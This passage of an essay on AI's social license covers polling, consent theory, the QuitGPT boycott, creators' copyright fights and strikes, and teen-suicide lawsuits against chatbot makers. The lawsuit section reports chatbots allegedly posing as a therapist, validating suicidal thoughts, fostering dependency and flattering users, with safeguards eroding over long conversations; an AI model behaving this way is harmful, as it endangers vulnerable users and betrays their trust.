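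Few Americans have reached the approval level of social license. Only 9% are more excited than concerned about AI, and only 8% have much confidence in AI companies. It is harder to tell whether the rest accept AI grudgingly or have withdrawn their acceptance, because the difference depends partly on whether they act to stop it. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may later join a protest or do nothing.

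One can reasonably argue that Americans are withdrawing their acceptance of AI. Far more of them are worried about AI than in 2021, most want its development to slow down, and young adults have become much more hostile to it in the past year. The share of Americans who call AI a top priority tripled in ten months.

Another reading is that people have routine complaints about AI but care much more about the price of food. Most of the evidence favors this reading, at least up to the autumn of 2026. Overall concern has hardly changed since 2023, and distrust of AI companies was the same in 2026 as in 2024. CBS found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. It is also odd to say that people are withdrawing approval they never gave, since even in 2021 only 18% were more excited than concerned.

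Annenberg's two surveys give the clearest evidence, because 1,241 people answered both. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought there was too little regulation went from 65% to 68%. Only the change on data centers was larger than chance could easily explain.

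Most Americans therefore seem to be at the acceptance level, and want conditions that they don't think anyone has imposed. Britons look similar, although there is less evidence of how their views have changed. The weakest part of the argument that the public is only grumbling is the claim that people rank AI as a low priority, which was much truer in December 2025 than in October 2026. AI rose in priority during an election campaign in which data centers were a major issue, so the increase may fade. If AI instead catches up with healthcare as a priority, it will be hard to keep calling the public's complaints grumbling.

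## Do wide use and company outreach show public acceptance?

Wide use is good evidence that people accept AI products, but weak evidence that they accept the development of riskier models. Companies have asked the public for its views, mostly on how models should behave rather than whether to build them.

### The case that people accept AI

ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users in June 2026, faster than any app before it, according to TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026). Most of these users could stop at any time. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from Pew's February survey that 49% of U.S. adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use them daily. Three in ten adults say chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% say chatbots hurt it.

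Many users also say they would want a lot of money to stop using AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user would want $124.50, up from $98 in 2025, and 12% turned down even $500. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives a benefit of about $172 billion a year.

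But enthusiasts pull the average up. The median was only about $11, so half of users said they would go without AI for a month for less than a typical subscription costs. The researchers never paid anyone to stop, so these answers may differ from what people would do.

Far fewer people pay for AI than use it. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that 2.9% of American consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026, based on card records, and that the four largest providers kept 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year. A quarter of the users Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed said they had a paid subscription, but that survey left out non-users and may have counted subscriptions that employers pay for.

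The same February Pew survey found that 40% of adults expected AI to harm society. Those adults could all be non-users, since 51% of adults don't use chatbots. But 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, so at least 20% of adults both use chatbots and have this concern. That is about two in five users. By the same arithmetic, at least a quarter of users think AI is advancing too quickly.

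Cyrus Beschloss, who runs a marketplace for personal data, suggested that opponents of data centers would find it hard to give up ChatGPT. He may be right, but people can rely on a technology and still want stricter limits on it, just as someone can drive to work and want stricter limits on exhaust fumes.

### Does using a product count as consent?

Tacit consent is consent inferred from conduct, such as using a service. John Locke relied on it in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) to explain why people must obey a government they never expressly agreed to. He argued that anyone who benefits from any part of a country's territory tacitly consents to its laws for as long as the benefit lasts, even if they only lodge there for a week or travel on the highway. By analogy, people who benefit from ChatGPT might have tacitly consented to OpenAI's work.

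David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about leaving his country. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, since to leave he "must leap into the ocean, and perish".

Hume's objection hardly applies to people who choose to use a chatbot, because they can easily stop. Half of American adults don't use one, and 60% of those give lack of interest as a reason, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Not using a chatbot is therefore poor evidence of opposition, just as using one is poor evidence of support. The objection is stronger for employees whose managers require them to use AI. It is also hard to see how people could consent to something they don't know they are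 using, and 10% of adults weren't sure whether they read AI summaries in search results.

Catastrophic risk is much closer to Hume's ship, since nobody can get off by deleting ChatGPT.

The philosopher A. John Simmons argued in 1979 that silence or conduct counts as consent only if people know that someone is asking for it, have a reasonable chance to object, and would not suffer terribly for objecting. If a manager asks whether anyone minds moving a meeting to Tuesday and nobody speaks, everyone has probably agreed. Asking a chatbot to fix a cover letter does not meet the first condition, because the user has no idea that anyone might treat the request as consent to a risk of extinction.

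### Products people use but wish did not exist

Economists usually assume that people who choose a product are better off because it exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than 1,000 American college students in *Product market traps in social media*. They first asked how much money each student would need to quit TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The researchers would later draw a payment at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, because naming too high an amount could mean missing an offer they would have accepted.

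The researchers then asked students how much they would need to be paid to quit if other participating students at their university were also asked to quit. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants to quit together.

| Average answer from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
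| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

The average user wanted $55 to give up TikTok while others kept using it, but would have paid $24 to get rid of it for everyone. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, even though they would prefer it didn't exist. Users most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. The study found no such trap for a maps app, which suggests that the students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology.

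The size of the trap is uncertain. Students aren't typical of all users, and although 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform in the experiment, only 33% said they preferred a world without it when asked directly. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that participants saw about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen. Those who thought it more likely valued Instagram even less.

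Chatbots probably fall somewhere between TikTok and maps. A chatbot can translate a letter even if nobody else uses chatbots. But a student who would rather write her own essays may use AI to keep up with classmates who use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people only about giving up AI tools themselves, and TikTok also looks valuable when measured that way. A better test would ask students how much they would pay, or want to be paid, for their whole class to lose access.

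### Does accepting a chatbot mean accepting the next model?

Accepting a product also does not mean accepting its successor. A patient who takes an approved drug has not volunteered to test the next one, even though her payment may help fund the trial. Similarly, Claude subscribers help fund Anthropic's next model without agreeing to its risks.

People can also like and buy a product but want new versions to arrive more slowly. In the 2023 study, 91% of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. The question was hypothetical, and it was about phones, which don't become dangerous when they improve.

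Even if users accept each new model by coming back after its release, as a defender of the companies could argue, they can accept it only once it is out. If training or releasing the model could cause a catastrophe, the company has by then already taken that risk on their behalf.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

In February 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT. Resist and Unsubscribe, a wider boycott of technology companies, also recommended canceling, saying ChatGPT was tied to donations to President Trump and to the immigration enforcement agency ICE. On February 27, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified military networks, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing a deal over ethical concerns.

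The next day, US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% from the day before, according to Sensor Tower data in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, while downloads of Claude rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. Claude became the most popular iPhone app, and one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

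These percentages do not show how many people left. If 10,000 people normally uninstall the app in a day, a 295% rise means 39,500 did, a tiny share of a billion users. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that QuitGPT had claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel by June. That is 0.07% of ChatGPT's monthly users in June, and some people who pledge never cancel.

The boycott showed that customers will punish an AI company for its actions. But many of them seem to have moved to Claude, another frontier model, so leaving ChatGPT doesn't show that they reject frontier AI. Lisa reports that consumers increasingly see the main chatbots as close substitutes, so switching is also easy. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that QuitGPT's complaints had broadened by June to include OpenAI's power and future ambitions, though these too were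 complaints about one company.

### How do company leaders explain the distrust?

According to TechRadar, Satya Nadella warned at Davos in January 2026 that AI could lose its "social permission" to use energy. He wanted to see it improve health, education and government efficiency, and make businesses more competitive. On this view, companies earn permission by being useful. That may work for electricity use, where people can weigh the benefits against a drawback they understand, but a useful model can still be dangerous.

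In a post on X on August 15, 2026, Dario Amodei called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades. He said people suspect that companies and governments are always "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought a glitzy marketing campaign would fail because most people now find the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). He conceded that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises.

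Amodei was answering Gavin Baker, an investor who had argued on X and the *All In* podcast that Amodei's warnings about AI had helped drive the backlash, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist*. Webull reports that Baker also said Amodei's push for stricter regulation could fuel opposition to data centers, and urged him to talk more about benefits such as advances in medicine.

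Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause. According to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, he said he had written about the benefits as well as the risks, and that social media clips made him sound gloomier than he was. He also argued that being honest about risks was no worse for public trust than ignoring them, and might be better.

The timing partly supports each side. Fortune (2026) points out that there was no real backlash to build on when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and warned about the technology, or when two leading safety researchers left OpenAI a year later. That counts against Baker's argument. But the one big jump in concern that Pew measured came in a period that included both Hinton's warning and the first months of ChatGPT, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

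Another commentary in Fortune (2026) supports Baker, arguing that airlines learned not to name their own dangers because doing so fixes them in people's minds. Warnings about AI have probably made some people more afraid, but they explain little of the opposition to data centers, where residents talk mostly about electricity bills, water and noise.

Even if Baker is right about the cause, his remedy has a serious flaw. If the risks are real and companies keep quiet about them, any public acceptance will be like that of the town that didn't know about the arsenic in its wells. Amodei has his own reasons to defend his record. Ma notes that Amodei and Sam Altman have softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepare to sell shares to the public.

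### Have companies given the public a say?

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams had applied. The teams tried methods such as online deliberation, but OpenAI said at the start that the results would not be binding. It later set up a small internal team to continue the work.

OpenAI later surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people largely agreed with the document and that the company made some changes where they did not. OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the agreement rate as 80% and lists new guidelines on political content among the changes.

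Anthropic went further in one respect by training a model on what people told it. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. They proposed 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles used in training. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A small research model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on tests of language and math. The effect on Anthropic's commercial models was modest. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

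Frazier proposes a more powerful body, a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would train for three months, serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models. AI companies, research groups and members of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions for consideration. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three, though it could use other constitutions for other customers.

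Ignoring the council's choice would therefore cost a company money, whereas ignoring the results of the OpenAI and Anthropic exercises would not have. But government and industry experts would write the council's training materials, which would give the companies a way to influence it. People outside the United States would have no seat. The council would choose a model's values, but not how capable the model could be or how much catastrophic risk its maker could take.

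Frazier also cites an earlier failure at Facebook, which once let users vote on policy changes but treated the result as binding only if 30% of them took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted, and 88% opposed changes that included ending the votes. Turnout was far below 1% of users, so Facebook went ahead with the changes. Companies that want such votes to bind them need to set a turnout requirement that users can meet.

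Research on mining suggests that people are more willing to accept a project when they feel heard, so exercises like these could raise acceptance without changing any important decision. Frazier calls this danger "participation washing". One way to check for it is to ask what the company would have done differently if the participants had said no. In their exercises, OpenAI and Anthropic would have adjusted a model's behavior and continued building the next one.

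Still, these outreach efforts gave people more influence than advertising, which doesn't collect their views. They also cost far less than the industry's political spending. OpenAI's ten grants totaled $1 million. Everything-PR reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that favors lighter AI regulation, and another $25 million to a group supporting Trump. Donations like these can help elect officials who prefer light rules even where most voters want stricter ones, so a win for the industry's candidates would not show that the public had changed its mind.

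## Why do writers, actors and artists dispute AI companies' right to proceed?

Writers, actors and artists object that AI companies trained models on their work without asking, and that those models may now compete with them. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concedes both points. It says frontier models need billions of inputs, many of them copyrighted, and "would not be able to learn without human creativity".

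The usual reply is that novelists also learn by reading other people's books, and nobody expects them to ask permission. Two federal judges in California disagreed about this comparison in June 2025. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, thought authors had no more reason to complain than they would about schools teaching children to write well, even if those children later wrote competing books. Two days later Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, replied that teaching children is nothing like creating a product that lets one person produce countless competing works with little effort.

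Chhabria's argument is stronger. A student who learns from a thriller writer may publish a dozen thrillers in a lifetime, while a model can write for millions of customers at once. But his argument is about competition, and a model trained only on books whose authors had agreed to it could compete just as much with other authors.

### Consent, credit and payment

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised stronger copyright laws in July 2026 to stop AI companies from using creative work without "consent, compensation or credit", as AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) put it. Campaigners often make these demands together, but a company can meet one and ignore the others. A company might, for example, pay a photographer for pictures it copied a year earlier without consent. A programmer may let anyone use her code for free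 as long as they credit her. A voice actor who hates the idea of a synthetic copy may refuse consent at any price.

Credit is the hardest demand to meet when work is used for training. A company could publish a list of the books it used, but it usually can't tell which of them shaped a particular sentence in the model's output. In film and television, credit mostly means the writer's name on the screen, which also affects later payments.

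All of these demands depend on disclosure, because an illustrator can't refuse or charge for a use she doesn't know about. The British performers' union Equity objects to the lack of transparency, consent and payment in its petition *Protect Performers*, hosted by Megaphone UK. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, calls for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Its stated aim is fair terms for the creative industries, not the rejection of technology.

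### What the Hollywood strikes won

American film and television writers went on strike on May 2, 2023, after the studios rejected their union's proposed limits on AI and offered yearly meetings about technology instead. The strike lasted 148 days, according to the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Negotiations* (2023). Under the contract that ended it, AI can't count as a writer, and a studio can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The studio must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't force them to.

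The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted that the union kept the right to challenge such training.

Actors went on strike on July 14, 2023, and stayed out for 118 days. They feared that a studio would scan an actor once and reuse the scan forever. Under their contract, a studio needs an actor's consent to make or use a digital replica (a computer-generated copy of the actor's voice or likeness) and must describe how it will use the replica. If the studio scans an actor for a film and uses the replica in scenes that would have taken three days to shoot, it generally owes the actor three days' pay.

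Video game performers went on strike over similar issues on July 26, 2024. One dispute was whether protections should cover performers whose movements a studio records to animate a character, even when players would never recognize them. The strike ended in June 2025, and about 95% of voting members approved the contract the next month. The contract requires consent and disclosure for replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent to new material made with their replicas during a strike. Without that clause, a company could have kept using a replica of a striking actor's voice. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA reported that a separate 2025 contract for advertisements also included terms on consent, pay and control.

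Neither the writers nor the screen actors struck in 2026. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* says studios must now notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates material. The union can then ask to discuss the license, including any pay for writers. These terms are much weaker than the rule on replicas, because writers can't veto the license and the studio doesn't have to pay them.

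The actors' 2026 contract covers synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying a particular actor, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. RedShark News reports that a producer must show that a synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" before using it in place of a live actor or that actor's replica. The union expects this test, backed by arbitration, to limit synthetic performers to rare cases, but that will depend on what arbitrators accept as value.

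Actors approved the 2026 contract by 91% to 9%, but only 19% of ballots came back, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. In 2023 the vote was 78% to 22% on a turnout of 38%, by SAG-AFTRA's count. The share of eligible members who voted yes therefore fell from about 30% to 18%, even though the margin of approval grew. The members who didn't vote may have been content, busy or resigned. Unlike a survey, a union ballot is decided by a majority of votes cast, and the resulting contract binds everyone it covers, including those who didn't vote.

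Both 2026 contracts last four years instead of the usual three. That is a long time in AI, and unions generally can't strike over a contract's terms while it is in force. The contracts bind studios and producers, some of which, such as Amazon, build AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are not parties, so an actor's agreement with a film studio gives neither company any permission.

### Britain's opt-out proposal

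In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. The proposal also included measures to make developers more open about their training data. The opt-out rule relied on tacit consent, so even an illustrator who had never heard of it would have counted as agreeing. Many creators also thought opting out would be impractical.

The government's consultation drew about 11,500 responses. Some 80 officials read them all without using AI. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Statement of Progress* (2025) gives the preferences of the roughly 10,100 people and organizations that answered through the online survey:

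| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require a license in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |

(The remaining 1.5% gave no preference.)

More than 3,000 responses used template letters or survey answers that interested organizations had circulated. Even if all of these came through the online survey and backed compulsory licensing, about 83% of the other survey responses would still have backed it, so the templates don't explain the result. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because most responses came from creators and copyright owners, while most technology companies preferred one of the two exceptions. The consultation is good evidence that organized creators rejected the opt-out, but it can't show what the British public thought.

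Famous musicians led the opposition. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in February 2025, using its track titles to accuse the government of legalizing music theft. Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the best-known critics, and many prominent authors also protested, as Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons culture committee, recalls in ALCS's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026). The National Law Review calls the campaign well coordinated and successful.

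On March 18, 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. The government promised not to change copyright law until it was confident that reform would work. In August, it said in reply to Phelan's petition that it was still considering whether to make developers disclose their training data. By October, Dinenage was unsure which minister was in charge. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when a consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin.

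The campaign stopped a change in the law but did not give creators control over training. Companies still need a license to copy protected works in Britain for commercial AI training, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026). But they can train a model in a country with looser rules and then sell it to British customers.

### What the lawsuits say about permission

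American cases depend mostly on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider, among other things, what the copy is for and whether it harms the market for the original.

Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but that fair use did not cover the pirated books it had downloaded to build a library. The authors and the company settled for $1.5 billion in 2025. A different judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, though Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

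The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work, before costs and lawyers' fees. Authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the 482,460 eligible works by April. Only 350 valid opt-out requests, covering 1,802 works, arrived in time. The judge called this response overwhelmingly favorable.

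Authors responded favorably to the settlement, but that doesn't mean they accept what Anthropic did. The copying had already happened, and they could either take the money or face the cost and risk of suing alone. The settlement also gave Anthropic no permission for the future. Authors gave up claims over past copying for training, but kept any claims over what its models produce and over anything the company did from August 25, 2025 onward.

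Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it presented too little evidence that its models harmed their sales. He added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both June 2025 rulings depended on the facts before the court.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a legal research startup that had trained a competing product on Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions. The court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the use was not fair. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative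 AI cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors disagree about the ruling, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says it does a disservice to fair use.

New York judge Sidney Stein is due to decide whether OpenAI's training was fair use, in a group of cases that includes suits by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. OpenAI says its models learn from works without reproducing them, while publishers say it copied their work to build competing products. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the US government is among those supporting OpenAI's defense.

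If OpenAI wins in court, it will have the legal right to train on a novelist's books, but the novelist may resent it as much as before.

### Do creators reject AI itself?

Many creators use AI or would license their work to AI companies. In a 2023 Authors Guild survey, 90% of writers said authors should be paid when companies train AI on their work, and 23% already used generative AI in their own work. In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey of 258 British novelists, about a third used AI, mostly for tasks such as looking up information. Yet 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 59% said they knew that companies had trained models on their books without permission. Both surveys probably attracted writers with strong views on AI.

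Some creators have agreed on a price. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per title to let an AI company train on their books for three years, and some declined. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI but agreed in 2025 to license its articles to Amazon, reportedly for at least $20 million a year. The actor Michael Caine has licensed his voice to the AI company ElevenLabs.

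The public seems to side with creators on payment. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favors stricter AI rules, about seven in ten people said AI companies should pay news outlets for articles used in training. Many people also worry about creativity more broadly. In a 2025 Pew survey, 53% of Americans expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better. These polls don't show how much people care, since someone who thinks novelists deserve payment may still choose a cheaper chatbot from a company that didn't pay them.

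### What kind of license is this?

Creators are more like a mine's neighbors than the general public is. An AI company can identify many of them, their unions can negotiate for them, and they can withhold something the company wants. They can therefore ask for specific terms and payment in return for their acceptance.

A novelist has little power alone, because a company that wants a million books loses almost nothing if one author refuses. If all the authors refuse, the company has to negotiate or find other data. Actors and screenwriters can act together through their unions. Freelance illustrators and people who post stories online mostly can't, so a deal with Hollywood may leave out the creators who most need one. Most authors also learned that their work had been copied only after the models existed, whereas villagers who oppose a mine can block the road before digging starts.

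The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. In the Anthropic settlement, the administrator expected to spend about $15 million on finding owners and handling claims for 482,460 works, or about $31 each. At that rate, dealing with the owners of a billion web pages would cost roughly $31 billion before anyone got paid. But the administrator reached people connected with 99.5% of the listed books. Sag therefore seems right about the open web, but his argument is much weaker for published books, films and recorded music. Radio stations, for example, have long paid for songs through collecting societies instead of negotiating with every songwriter.

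Sag also argues that copyright, which belongs to individuals, is poorly suited to a collective harm such as a flood of AI-written books. This is a reason to address competition from AI through union contracts or new laws, which can protect people whose work nobody copied.

Even a perfect deal with creators would do almost nothing to address catastrophic risk. If every author, actor and musician whose work went into a model had agreed, received credit and been paid well, the model would be just as capable and dangerous as one trained on the same works without permission. The creators' agreement would cover only the use of their work, because they can't accept a risk of death on behalf of other people.

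Creators' demands could still affect that risk indirectly. Compulsory licensing would make training more expensive, which might slow development a little, and disclosure rules could help outside researchers see whether a company had trained a model on dangerous material. However, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was less than 1% of its valuation at the time, so payments of that size are unlikely to hold back a leading company for long. Deals could also weaken the broader opposition to AI companies, because creators are among their best-organized critics and many might stop campaigning once paid, even though everyone else would remain exposed to the same risk.

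## How have chatbot harms to teenagers affected public acceptance?

Lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots have led companies and governments to restrict how children use these products. The lawsuits seem to have done much less to change what Americans in general think of AI companies, which most people already distrusted before the first suit.

### What the families allege

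In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company runs Character.AI, an app where people talk with invented characters, mostly created by other users. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that a chatbot had posed as Sewell's romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged him and never told him to talk to a person who could help. She also said the app had no way of alerting an adult.

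Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), they allege that the chatbot made Adam dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

### Why chatbots can fail in this way

Companies train chatbots partly on how people rate their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. An agreeable chatbot does little harm when someone wants praise for a poem but can be dangerous when someone says life is hopeless. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

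Garcia also blames memory and long conversations. A chatbot that remembers a lonely teenager's worries and is available at 3 a.m. can come to seem like the friend who understands them best.

Safeguards can also weaken during long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, explains that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. This probably happens because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of despairing or romantic messages can outweigh its safety training.

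Warning signs may also be spread over several chats that each look harmless. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT short safety summaries that carry over from earlier conversations. In the company's own tests, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases (OpenAI).

### What have the courts decided?

No court has decided whether a chatbot contributed to either boy's death. In the Garcia case, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to accept this argument "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reports, and let the case continue against both the company and Google, which had licensed the company's technology.

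In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms or admit liability in the court filings (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's suit but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). By October, news reports described the suit as settled.

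OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for Adam's death. It argued in court that his "misuse" of the product contributed to the harm, and pointed out that users under 18 need a parent's consent (EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*). OpenAI also said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted only selected parts of the chats. The family accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety, according to the news site The Decoder.

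The Raine case is still at an early stage. In January 2026 a judge combined it with a dozen others in San Francisco (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). In August another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Most of the people in the ChatGPT product liability cases were not teenagers. Only two of the eight cases discussed in the lawyers' request to combine the lawsuits involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The five people whose families claimed wrongful death were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A law that protects only children would therefore not cover many of the alleged victims.

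### How did companies and governments respond?

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said it would send some sensitive conversations to models that follow its safety rules more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and four other companies to explain how they test chatbots and limit harm to children. The FTC was gathering information and had not accused any of the companies of breaking the law.

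OpenAI introduced the parental controls later that month. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes how they let parents restrict a teenager's account and receive safety alerts, but they work only if the family links its accounts. In January 2026 the company also began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, to apply teenage settings to people who had not given their real age.

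California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind users they know are minors, every three hours, that they are talking to AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

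Later that month, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Nolan reports that lawyers for some of the families worried about how a sudden cutoff would affect teenagers who had become dependent on the characters.

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, have since taken OpenAI to court. Florida sued in June 2026, and a federal judge sent the case back to a state court in September (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Eight more states sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

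In September 2026 the two largest US school districts also restricted AI. Education Week reported that New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These bans are weak evidence of a reaction to the suicides, because a district might ban AI to stop students from using it to write their essays. A school ban also does little about teenagers' private conversations with chatbots outside school.

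### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A loss of social license may explain only part of the failure, because the company also had other problems. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had no revenue when investors gave it that valuation, and that its founders and dozens of employees left for Google in 2024. The lawsuits probably weakened an already weak business, much as the vote in Tambogrande weakened a mining company that was already short of money.

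The bankruptcy caused another dispute over consent. The company planned to auction its users' data on December 1, including the chats of 2.1 million minors. According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, the only disclosed bidder had existed for one day when the company picked it. Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

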